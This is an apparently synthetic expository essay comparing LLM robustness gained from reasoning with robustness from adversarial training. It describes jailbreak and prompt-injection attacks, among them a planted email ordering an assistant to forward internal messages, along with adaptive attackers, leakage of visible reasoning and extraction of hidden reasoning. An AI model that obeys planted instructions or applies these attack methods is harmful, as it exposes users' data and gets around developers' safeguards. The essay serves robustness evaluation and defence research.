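# Does robustness from general reasoning last longer than robustness from targeted training?

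## Two sources of robustness, and what it means for robustness to last

Adversarial robustness is an AI model's ability to behave as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. Attacks on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, are usually text. A model receives its instructions, the user's messages and any documents through the same channel, so anyone who can add text to its input can try to steer it. Some of a model's robustness comes from targeted training, in which the developer collects attacks or forbidden requests and trains the model to respond to them correctly. Some also comes from the model's general ability to work out what its instructions require, which can help even against attacks it wasn't trained on. Developers replace their models every few months and attackers keep working in the meantime, so it matters which kind of robustness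 lasts longer.

### Attacks, and how to count them

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on language models by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer. For example, a publisher might set up a chatbot to discuss a detective novel and forbid it to reveal the ending. A reader could then get it to name the murderer by claiming to be the book's proofreader. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by planting instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a baking website might hide a line in a recipe telling AI assistants to recommend one brand of flour, so that a visitor who asks for a summary also gets an advertisement.

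The flour example is harmless, but the same trick can do damage when an assistant is able to act. In the system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1 (the document of test results released with the model), Anthropic describes an email whose hidden text orders an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker doesn't need to pick a target, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can hijack every assistant that summarises it.

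The standard measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The two are easy to confuse. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its automated attacker Shade against Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that, against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched on, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios (17.5%).

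The arithmetic behind the difference is simple if every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of working. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) work through the example of an attack with a success rate of $p = 1\%$ per attempt. Making 90 attempts produces at least one success about 60% of the time, although the attack itself has not improved.

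Real attacks depart from this formula, sometimes widely. If one request in a hundred always works and the other ninety-nine never do, the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a thousand. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, fell between that case and the formula. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% at ten attempts, which is close, and 99% at a hundred, which is far too high. This is probably because some scenarios take few attempts to break and others withstand almost all of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this variation with a beta–binomial distribution, which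 lets the success probability differ from one request to the next.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) develops a stricter count, in which a request is broken only if every attempt on it succeeds. An attack that works nine times in ten then scores 35% over ten attempts, compared with practically 100% under the "at least one" rule. The stricter count measures how dependable an attack is, but the "at least one" rule is usually right for judging a defence, since most attackers need to succeed only once.

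A person, or more often a program, also has to decide what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models and scored the results in several ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by a keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase, but only 2.7% of the time when another AI model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

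The same experimenters gave 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without using a jailbreak. In the baseline run, no judge found a success. When they sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request, the AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and the keyword check found at least one for all of them. Some of those replies were incoherent, and the figures are not estimates for current models. But for any model whose replies vary between runs, a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse again.

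The setting matters just as much. VentureBeat cited two results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

### Resistance from training

Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on average:

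$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct response, and $D$ is the distribution the training examples come from. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output $f(x)$ gets further from $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over examples, and $\min_f$ means that training adjusts the model to make this average as small as it can.

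Much refusal training fits this mould: $x$ is a forbidden request and $y$ is a refusal. Adversarial training puts a second search inside the first. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\mathcal{L}(f(t(x)),y)\Big]$$

The new symbol $t$ is a transformation of the input that leaves the correct response unchanged, such as a rewording that disguises a forbidden request without making it any more acceptable. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transformations under consideration. For each example, the inner maximum selects the transformation that most degrades the model's response, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to handle it. In practice the two steps alternate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the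 attacks as targeting the model's current state, so earlier attacks become outdated as the model changes and the trainer has to generate new ones.

The objective's weakness is that it only measures loss on disguises in $\mathcal{T}$. Suppose $\mathcal{T}$ contains three disguises, with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0. The inner search picks the third, training lowers its loss, and after enough rounds all three losses are near zero. A fourth disguise outside $\mathcal{T}$ might have a loss of 5.0 throughout, so the objective can look fully satisfied while the model remains highly vulnerable to that disguise.

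Developers can't put everything in $\mathcal{T}$. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a safety policy lets a developer check whether a given rewording still asks for something forbidden, but that there is no efficient way to explore all the rewordings beforehand. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know, attackers find others, and the cycle repeats.

Trained-in robustness may still extend beyond the training set. A model trained on three disguises may well learn something useful about a fourth. But the training objective doesn't guarantee this, so how far the protection spreads has to be tested by experiment. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that adversarial training strengthens models against the types of attack used in training but can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

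One response is to make $\mathcal{T}$ much bigger. Newer methods nudge the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, in whatever direction does most harm, instead of collecting actual sentences. This takes less compute than searching through text and covers disguises that no one has written down. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a scheme called WARDEN, which adjusts how much each attacked example counts during training. It reduced attack success rates substantially, using a similar amount of compute to earlier embedding methods. But someone has still chosen the set, which now consists of nudges to embeddings, and an attack that works quite differently, for example over several turns of conversation, needn't resemble any of them.

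### Resistance from reasoning

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. The thinking budget limits how much of this work a model may do, usually measured in tokens (the word fragments models process). A bigger budget gives the model more room to check a request against a security specification, which is a stated or learned rule about what to ignore or refuse.

With the flour advertisement, the check might run as follows. The user asked for a summary of a recipe. Under the specification, users give instructions and web pages supply information. The line about flour came from the web page and is an instruction the user didn't give, so the model leaves it out. No step depends on the wording of the hidden line or on whether anything like it appeared in training, which is the main reason to expect robustness from reasoning to carry over to new attacks.

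However, Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for the check to work. The model must be able to separate its input into parts, so that it can tell data from instructions. A specification must exist. The model must know the specification, either from its input or from memory. And it must be able to apply the specification to cases unlike those in its training, because attackers will supply such cases. Extra thinking helps only with the last condition.

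They compare the specification to a law and the model to a judge. More time helps a judge reach better decisions when the law is clear, but it doesn't fix loopholes in the law. Their experiments on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, roughly fit this comparison. More thinking reduced the success of most attacks where the rules were clear. But on requests for harmful help, where even human graders often disagreed, attackers could still find phrasings that the rules didn't plainly exclude.

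General ability also doesn't automatically make a model robust. Developers had made models enormously larger by 2024, but Zaremba and colleagues judged that size alone had brought little protection, if any. Their January 2025 results were early evidence that letting models reason for longer might make them more robust.

### Four tests of durability

Robustness that lasts has to survive several kinds of change, and doing well on one is no guarantee of doing well on another.

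The mildest change is an unseen attack, a type that the developer never trained against. Testers usually check this with static attacks, which don't adapt to the defence, or with transferred attacks, developed on a different model.

An adaptive attacker is a harder test. This attacker knows how the defence works, or at least sees the model's replies, and uses that information to revise the attack. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full access to the model's internals, access to the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and access to only the finished text. They also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they don't consider a defence secure if a day's work on rented hardware can break it. Attacks of this kind broke twelve published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%.

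In this invented example, a defence can pass the first test and fail the second. A developer trains a model on three families of disguised request. All three happen to have odd formatting, and the model learns the shortcut of refusing whenever the formatting is odd. One tester tries a fourth family, which is new to the model but also has odd formatting. Then a second tester reads each refusal and changes the attack before trying again. Both testers use the same 100 scenarios.

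| Attacker (invented figures) | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, no defence | Scenarios broken, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks of an unseen type | 1 | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Fixed attacks of an unseen type | 50 | 90 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Attacks revised after each refusal | 50 | 95 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

Judged by the first row, the defence looks excellent, and the claim that it generalises to unseen attacks would be true. The second row separates the effect of persistence from that of adaptation, which a comparison of only the first and third rows would have mixed together. Fifty fixed attempts raise the count from 2 to 9, and fifty revised ones raise it to 88, because the second tester soon notices that plain formatting gets through.

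Retraining is the third test. Developers keep training a model after its safety training, and customers train it further to adapt it to their own work. This changes the same weights that produced the model's refusals, and unless the new data include attacks, the training objective doesn't penalise the model for losing them. Retraining could also reduce robustness that comes from reasoning, by weakening the model's habit of checking the specification. Researchers can measure any loss by running the same attacks before and after retraining.

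Finally, lasting robustness has to hold as both attackers and the models they target become more capable. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports that against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on, the share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.3% to 19.47%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 7 to 36. Anthropic considers this a very permissive test because the attacker had trained on the test scenarios, but the model's apparent robustness still depended heavily on which attacker it faced.

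Models also improve, but unevenly. A new model can resist third-party attacks at least about as well as its predecessor and still be less robust to malicious requests from its own users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of the previous model, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test it includes. But in the company's tests of coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

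### Why the two sources are hard to separate

Commercial models have both kinds of resistance, because they have had safety training and can also reason. They also have external safeguards, such as filters and monitors, that can stop an attack that would have worked on the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A difference between the two in a jailbreak test could therefore come entirely from the safeguards.

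Safeguards can distort a score in either direction. In the first Shade coding test, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, a much worse result than Sonnet 5's. That rate almost entirely measures an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter for cybersecurity content was passing requests to it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had served 95% of the requests that got a valid response. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A different safeguard, which inspects incoming material for planted instructions, cut the rate to 2.05%, but that improvement doesn't measure either model's own resistance.

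Switching off reasoning doesn't clearly show how much it contributes to robustness, because the effect differed between the two models. The stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 40.30% of attempts against Sonnet 5 without reasoning, compared with 19.47% with it. Against Opus 5, the attacker did slightly worse when reasoning was off, succeeding in 84.94% of attempts compared with 90.93%. Some of Opus 5's answers also came from a fallback model, so its results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

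Reasoning ability is itself a product of training, so if "trained-in" meant everything that training produces, it would cover all of a model's behaviour. The two kinds of robustness differ in what the training targeted. If a model learned to reason on mathematics problems and ignores a planted instruction because it recognises that the user never gave it, its robustness is reasoning-derived. The robustness is trained-in if the model ignores the instruction because it practised on thousands of planted instructions.

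Many real cases mix the two sources of robustness. In their tests with forbidden requests, Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for the task and didn't show the model the relevant policies, relying instead on what it already knew of them from safety training. The model had learned the rules in training, but it had to reason to apply them to requests disguised in ways it had never seen.

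## Measuring how much protection comes from reasoning

The most direct way to measure how much reasoning protects a model is to repeat the same attacks at several thinking budgets, keeping the model and its instructions fixed. The model's weights, including the effects of its safety training, stay the same, so if attacks succeed less often at larger budgets, the extra thinking is responsible. Safety training can still contribute to the gain, since the model may be recalling rules from that training as it thinks.

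### The procedure

Write $S(a,b)$ for the attack success rate when the attacker spends effort $a$ and the model has a thinking budget of $b$. Effort can mean the number of attempts, the length of the malicious text, the number of instructions planted in a web page, or the number of steps an optimiser runs. The tester measures $S$ at many combinations of the two and usually draws the results as a heat map. At a given level of attacker effort, the protection gained by raising the budget from $b_0$ to $b_1$ is

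$$S(a,b_0)-S(a,b_1).$$

If an evaluation tests only one level of attacker effort to save money, a difference of zero in attack success between reasoning budgets is hard to interpret. A very weak attack fails at every reasoning budget and a very strong one succeeds at every budget, so the difference is zero in both cases, even if more reasoning would have helped a lot against an attack of intermediate strength.

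Varying both the reasoning budget and the number of attempts also shows how much harder an attacker must work when the model reasons for longer. Suppose ten attempts break 40% of scenarios at a small budget, but the attacker needs forty attempts to break the same 40% at a large budget. The extra reasoning has quadrupled the number of attempts needed, and a developer can compare that increase with the amount of reasoning added.

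*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between lengthening a single line of reasoning, sampling several complete answers and choosing among them, and searching over partial answers. These methods use computing power differently and fail in different ways, so two experiments with the same nominal budget may not be comparable. Most work on robustness lengthens a single line of reasoning. Testers do this by requesting a higher effort setting, cutting the reasoning off at a chosen length, or switching reasoning on.

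### Results on o1-preview and o1-mini

Zaremba and colleagues ran the best-known version of this experiment in January 2025. OpenAI has since replaced both of the models they tested, so the numbers are out of date, but the design is still the one to learn from. They had the models reason for longer, as one would for a hard maths problem, did no adversarial training for the tasks, and told the models nothing about the attacks.

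The simplest tasks were arithmetic. Each prompt contained an addition, a multiplication or a competition maths problem, together with a marked block of text that the model was told to ignore. The attacker could write anything inside the block, and its goal was to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Wrong sums are not a practical threat, but these attacks can be scored unambiguously because each problem has one correct answer and the attacker is aiming for one specific answer.

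A static attack filled the block with examples of a model going along with the attacker. Longer blocks worked better, but at any fixed length, the success rate tended towards zero as the target model thought more. An adaptive attacker, a second AI model that received descriptions of its failures and had up to 25 attempts, also did worse when the target model thought more.

The strongest attacker had access to the model's internals and optimised the embeddings directly, which an ordinary customer can't do. Extra thinking helped the model resist this attacker on nearly all the tasks, though an attacker with enough unrestricted embeddings still succeeded almost every time. The model did worst when the maths problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

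Attack success sometimes rose before it fell as the model got more time to think. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, a model with very little thinking time often failed to do so. Zaremba and colleagues believe it lacked the computation to carry out the attacker's instruction. The attack began to work with a little more thinking time and stopped working with a lot more. A tester who tried only the two smallest thinking budgets would have concluded that reasoning makes models less safe.

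The browsing task was closer to real use. The model received a question that is hard to answer from memory and a web page containing the answer. The page also contained planted instructions to output a particular word, and the attacker's effort was measured by the number of these instructions. More thinking cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. In a harder version, the model received a series of web results with the attack in the last one, and the attack's success rate approached zero once the model's thinking passed a certain amount.

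A third group of tests used only rules from OpenAI's specification for its models that leave no doubt about what counts as a violation. With more thinking, attacks again succeeded less often, and a version of o1 that reads images made fewer mistakes on manipulated pictures.

### Clear rules and unclear ones

The results were different for requests for harmful help. The adaptive attacker was given a forbidden request and could rewrite it in any way that kept the reply relevant to the original. It succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model thought. The static attack's success rate was below 5% on the original requests but reached 25% on a reworded set, where thinking longer had no obvious benefit.

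Zaremba and colleagues attribute the contrast to how clear the rules are. An instruction to ignore a marked block settles every case, so a model that thinks for longer has a definite answer to find. A policy against assisting wrongdoing leaves some cases undecided, and longer thinking can't resolve those. For example, one reply marked as a failure described how plagiarists have avoided detection in the past and discussed how to catch them. The automated grader counted this as assistance, but the experimenters saw nothing illegal in it.

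This explanation covers two problems. Sometimes the policy is vague enough that careful readers would disagree about it, and sometimes it may be clear but the grader applies a different one. In this experiment, the grader compared the reply with the original harmful request. The attacker usually began by removing the harmful intent from that request, after which OpenAI's policy might well have permitted an answer. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the flat result for the adaptive attacker to this mismatch rather than to a lack of robustness.

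That explanation may be right, but it is also convenient, since a developer could dismiss almost any jailbreak the same way. Two other experiments on the same family of models partly test it.

In one experiment, the experimenters combined 60 requests that OpenAI's policies forbid with 35 known jailbreaks. They scored each request by the average of its worst 10% of replies, to simulate an attacker with a good idea of which jailbreaks would do the most damage. Robustness rose almost steadily with more thinking. The grader came from the same benchmark as before, so it alone can't explain the flat result. The adaptive attacker's freedom to rewrite a request until little of its harmful intent remained also matters.

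In the other experiment, forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, trying to make it break its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The order of the levels was random, and the testers didn't know which one they faced. Expert human judges assessed the results. The testers continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each level. The experimenters then tried every successful attack at the other four levels, so each level was tested with 80 transferred attacks.

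| Requested thinking level | Average attempts per successful attack | Transferred attacks that succeeded (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 29 (36%) |
| 2 | 16.8 | 24 (30%) |
| 3 | 15.6 | 17 (21%) |
| 4 | 15.9 | 16 (20%) |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 15 (19%) |

The average number of attempts per successful attack roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest. If every attempt had the same chance of working, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 9% to about 4%. The increase wasn't smooth, as levels 2, 3 and 4 had practically the same average, and each average is based on only 20 successes.

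The figures for transferred attacks need more caution. Only 14 attacks separate the lowest level from the highest, and the top three levels differ by one attack each. The levels also faced different attacks. All 80 attacks tried at the lowest level had beaten a model that was thinking for longer, while all 80 tried at the highest level had beaten only models that were thinking less. If beating a model that thinks for longer takes a better attack, the lowest level faced stronger attacks, which explains some of the difference.

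Still, people judging against the real policies found that thinking helped with harmful content, which the adaptive automated test had not shown. This supports the view that the flat result was partly a grading problem. It doesn't support the stronger claim that attack success falls toward zero, as it did for arithmetic, because the testers reached their 20 successes at every level of thinking, including the highest.

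### Open models, and a rival explanation for flat refusals

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, July 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens using a method called budget forcing. The tester's software ends the reasoning and asks for the final answer when the model reaches its token limit, and adds a word that prompts the model to continue if it tries to finish early.

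Resistance here means the share of attacks that fail. For QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% at the smallest reasoning budget to about 75% at the largest. Resistance to prompt extraction, in which the user tries to make the model reveal a secret in its instructions, rose from around 60% to 80%. Most of the other models showed the same trend. But the refusal rate for harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

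This fits the distinction between clear and unclear rules fairly well. In the injection test, the prompt identified the block containing the model's task and included an explicit instruction not to follow instructions found anywhere else. Wu and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to these explicit instructions, which a model has more opportunity to notice and apply when it has more tokens. The harmful requests came with no such instructions, so the models had to rely on what they had been trained to refuse. The injection results therefore measure how well a model applies a rule stated in its prompt, and are less informative about an assistant whose developer never wrote the rule down.

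Another possible reason for the flat refusals, unrelated to ambiguity, is that the models hardly use their thinking to decide whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on four open-weight models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, before it had written anything of substance. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant replies) of up to 88%.

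They also cut the reasoning off partway and sampled eight final answers from each fragment. To measure how undecided the model still was, they used

$$4q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of the eight answers that are refusals. The measure is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, its average was already below 0.2. The text often seemed to weigh the request up for much longer, but roughly three quarters of these apparent changes of mind came when the outcome was practically settled.

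If refusals work that way, a clearer policy wouldn't be enough to make longer thinking useful. The model would also have to decide later or revise its decision more readily.

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more of everything, which the earlier experiments on harmful requests mostly didn't check for. Ri and colleagues therefore tested 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which looked suspicious. Switching reasoning on didn't make any of the four models better on both sets. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused more of both. Varying the length of the reasoning gave similar results.

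Some evidence shows robustness falling as models are allowed to reason more. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes complied with more harmful requests as their reasoning limit rose towards 1,024 tokens, and with the fewest when reasoning was off. On a second, harder set of jailbreaks, the attack success rate stayed high until the limit was extremely short. These limits are small compared with 16,000 tokens, so the results don't show what happens when models can reason at much greater length.

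### Later models: the direction varies

Experiments from 2026 make it hard to maintain that more thinking helps in general, even against prompt injection.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested agents on simulated banking, messaging, office and travel tasks. They replayed each task exactly up to the point where the agent read a planted instruction, then ran the rest several times each with reasoning off and on. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an AI attacker against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, froze the attacker, and ran it at three effort settings. *Safety Paradox* (2026) tried a single jailbreak on several models, varying the amount of reasoning. Each row below compares the least and most reasoning in one of these tests. The tests differ too much for meaningful comparisons between rows.

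| Model | Attack and measure | Success, least reasoning | Success, most reasoning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt injection, share of runs | 42% | 32% | Jia and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Prompt injection, share of runs (banking only) | 6% | 51% | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompt injection, share of runs (banking and messaging) | 62% | 80% | Jia and colleagues |
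| GPT-5.6-Terra | Prompt injection, share of scenarios broken within ten attempts | 48.4% | 43.6% | Yin and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Jailbreak, share of requests | 98.7% | 0.2% | *Safety Paradox* |
| Gemma 4 26B | Jailbreak, share of requests | 98.8% | 76.3% | *Safety Paradox* |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Jailbreak, share of requests | 43.5% | 95.2% | *Safety Paradox* |

The results for Nemotron and Gemini are hard to reconcile with the account based on clear rules. An agent clearly shouldn't obey text planted by a stranger, yet these agents obeyed it more often when they reasoned. This may be because the main attack in these tests impersonates the user. The agent then seems to have two requests from the same person, and the rule "obey the user" appears to cover both. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule, but it doesn't necessarily help the model tell who wrote each part of its input. If the model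 mistakes the attacker for the user, reasoning may make it carry out the attacker's request more carefully.

A second possibility is that a weak agent without reasoning fails to complete the attacker's task, as o1 does when it has too little time to multiply by seven. Jia and colleagues didn't test either explanation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes a third reason models differ, which is that extra thinking helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the training data.

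With more reasoning, the share of individual attack attempts that succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra fell as expected, but only from 19.4% at low effort to 17.6%. In one of the three task areas, high effort did worse than medium. The attacker had trained against this model, which made it a much more demanding opponent than a page of fixed instructions. The comparison also starts at low effort rather than zero, so it measures only the effect of additional reasoning. The first few hundred tokens of reasoning could provide most of the protection.

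Jailbreaks of GPT-OSS-20B succeeded far less often when the model reasoned more. At low effort, it used 55 tokens of reasoning and the attack succeeded 91.2% of the time. The success rate dropped to 6.9% at medium effort, with 484 tokens, and to 0.2% at high effort, with 3,843 tokens. This is the best evidence here that reasoning can protect against harmful requests. However, *Safety Paradox* attributes the result to OpenAI having trained the model to recall and apply safety rules as it reasons, so the protection doesn't come purely from reasoning. GPT-5 also doesn't show the same pattern, as the attack succeeded 33.7% of the time at low effort and around 51.5% at medium and high.

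### When the reasoning is exposed or can trigger actions

All the results so far count only the model's final answer or action. But some developers also show users the reasoning, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. Wu and colleagues therefore scored the reasoning too, and counted a failure whenever it contained the content the attacker wanted, regardless of the final answer.

The trend reversed. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Its resistance to prompt extraction fell by roughly 60 percentage points, and resistance to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points across the models.

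The argument behind this is short. Suppose that each token of reasoning has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, for example by revealing a secret, whatever the model has written so far. The formula for repeated attempts then applies, with tokens in place of attempts: the chance of at least one harmful token among $L$ is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With $p = 0.0001$, or one token in ten thousand, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens of reasoning, 9.5% for 1,000 and about 80% for 16,000. The increase comes entirely from the longer reasoning, since $p$ is the same in each case.

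The weak point is the assumption that the risk per token never drops below $p$. If a model notices a planted instruction early, decides to ignore it, and spends the rest of its reasoning on the user's task, the risk per token may fall close to zero. For example, if the risk starts at 0.0001 per token and halves every 1,000 tokens, the total risk levels off at about 13%.

Some evidence suggests that the risk falls in this way. For Qwen3-8B on banking tasks, Jia and colleagues estimate that 66% of the variation in whether the agent obeyed was already fixed when it read the planted instruction. The share rose to 78% after 30% of the reasoning and to 87% after 70%. These figures describe the agent's decision, not the words in its reasoning, but they suggest that later tokens matter less than early ones.

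The assumption also fails if the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, just as the formula for repeated attempts fails when only a few requests can be broken. If only one prompt in a hundred can produce a harmful token, the chance of a harmful token on a randomly chosen prompt cannot exceed 1%.

A weaker claim still holds. If a longer piece of reasoning begins with all the tokens of a shorter one, it is at least as likely to contain something harmful. This applies when the tester controls length by cutting reasoning off, but it may not apply to an effort setting, which can change how the model reasons from the first sentence.

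How much the reversal matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password has it as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions are as usable there as in the answer. In prompt injection, the attacker generally wants the model to act, so a model that mentions the planted instruction before ignoring it does little harm. The steepest fall, from 90% to below 20%, was for prompt injection and is therefore the least worrying, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

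This changes if the model can use tools while reasoning. A payment it makes partway through takes effect even if its final answer is faultless. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools within their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to planted tool calls fell from 100% at 100 reasoning tokens to about 87% at 8,000. A constant risk of only 0.000017 per token would produce that fall. The experiment is a proof of concept, since the models could not actually use tools this way.

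Hiding a model's reasoning stops attackers from simply reading it, but they may still be able to extract it. In a public contest run by Gray Swan, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Attackers can also target the reasoning process. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that higher reasoning effort gave no extra protection against such attacks, and *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that very long reasoning can weaken refusals.

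### How the measurement can mislead

Rising scores on a static test set are easy to over-interpret. The injection test behind QwQ-32B's improvement consists of 500 fixed prompts, and the "attack" can be as mild as an unrelated general-knowledge question in the middle of a document. A model that ignores 75% of such questions has become better at following its instructions, but this percentage can't be used to estimate how often it would resist a real attacker.

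Static sets can also be too easy to show an effect. GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 4.1% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set, compared with 44.9% in FORTRESS, which experts wrote to be difficult. Varying the budget on AdvBench could therefore reduce compliance by at most about four percentage points. Ri and colleagues left out the easier sets for this reason.

A tester can request more reasoning from a model without getting it. In *Safety Paradox*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used about 120 tokens of reasoning at every effort setting, and the jailbreak succeeded between 93.7% and 96.2% of the time. These results don't show whether more reasoning would help this model, because the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

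Plotting attack success against the tokens the model actually used, instead of the level requested, would mix the effect of thinking with the difficulty of the input, because models think for longer about inputs that confuse them. At every requested level except the lowest, Zaremba and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases. In some of those cases, the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

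The charts for the adaptive attacker have a related weakness. They show the model's total thinking over a series of attempts, which ends as soon as an attack works. The longer the model resists, the more thinking it accumulates, which could make thinking look more protective than it is.

Medical trials have the same problem when patients don't take their pills, and the standard solution also applies here. The main comparison should be between the settings the tester assigned. The report should also give the number of tokens used, as a check that the settings changed how much the model reasoned.

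Forcing a model to use its full budget also has drawbacks. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes how models can become repetitive and less accurate when forced to continue past their natural stopping point. Ri and colleagues found that forced extra reasoning barely changed how often models refused. If a model would normally stop after 1,000 tokens, a result at 16,000 mostly measures the effect of padding.

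Researchers should check the grading method before the experiment begins. In the browsing test on o1, success meant that the model output one particular word, and the automated grader agreed with human evaluators every time. There is no such simple test for replies to harmful requests. Ri and colleagues used four automated graders and, where they needed a yes-or-no label, counted a reply as a refusal only if at least three agreed. That reduces the influence of any one grader, but it doesn't help if all four apply a stricter or looser policy than the developer's, so someone still has to check a sample of the replies against the developer's policy.

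Finally, reasoning makes results noisier. Jia and colleagues found that without reasoning, two runs of the same task agreed 90% to 99% of the time for most of the models. With reasoning on, agreement ranged from 65% to 94%. For Qwen3-8B on three of the four groups of tasks, identifying the more likely outcome with 90% confidence took between 3 and 11 runs per task. Averages over many tasks are steadier, but noise can still hide small effects. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered the attack success rate by 4.6 percentage points, but an experimenter who ran each task only once would have had a 14% chance of finding an increase instead.

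## Measuring how far trained-in protection extends to new attacks

A tester can change a model's thinking budget with one setting. Trained-in robustness takes more work to measure, because someone has to train the model against one attack and then test it on attacks it wasn't trained against.

### The procedure

Each test attack should differ from the training attack in only one respect. Running the same attack with more computing power shows whether training blocked it or only slowed it. Switching to another method shows whether the protection depends on how the attacker searches for a working attack. Moving the attack to a different part of the input shows whether the model has learned to discount the malicious text itself or just any text in the place where it usually appears.

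Each test attack also needs a baseline from before the training. If a new attack succeeds 15% of the time against the trained model, that is impressive if it used to succeed 80% of the time and means nothing if it always succeeded 15% of the time. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, use the relative reduction

$$\nu=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha},$$

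where $\alpha$ is the attack success rate without the defence and $\alpha_d$ is the rate with it. Suppose training cuts the attack it used from 90% to 9%, and an unfamiliar attack from 60% to 45%. The reductions are 90% and 25%, so most of the protection didn't carry over.

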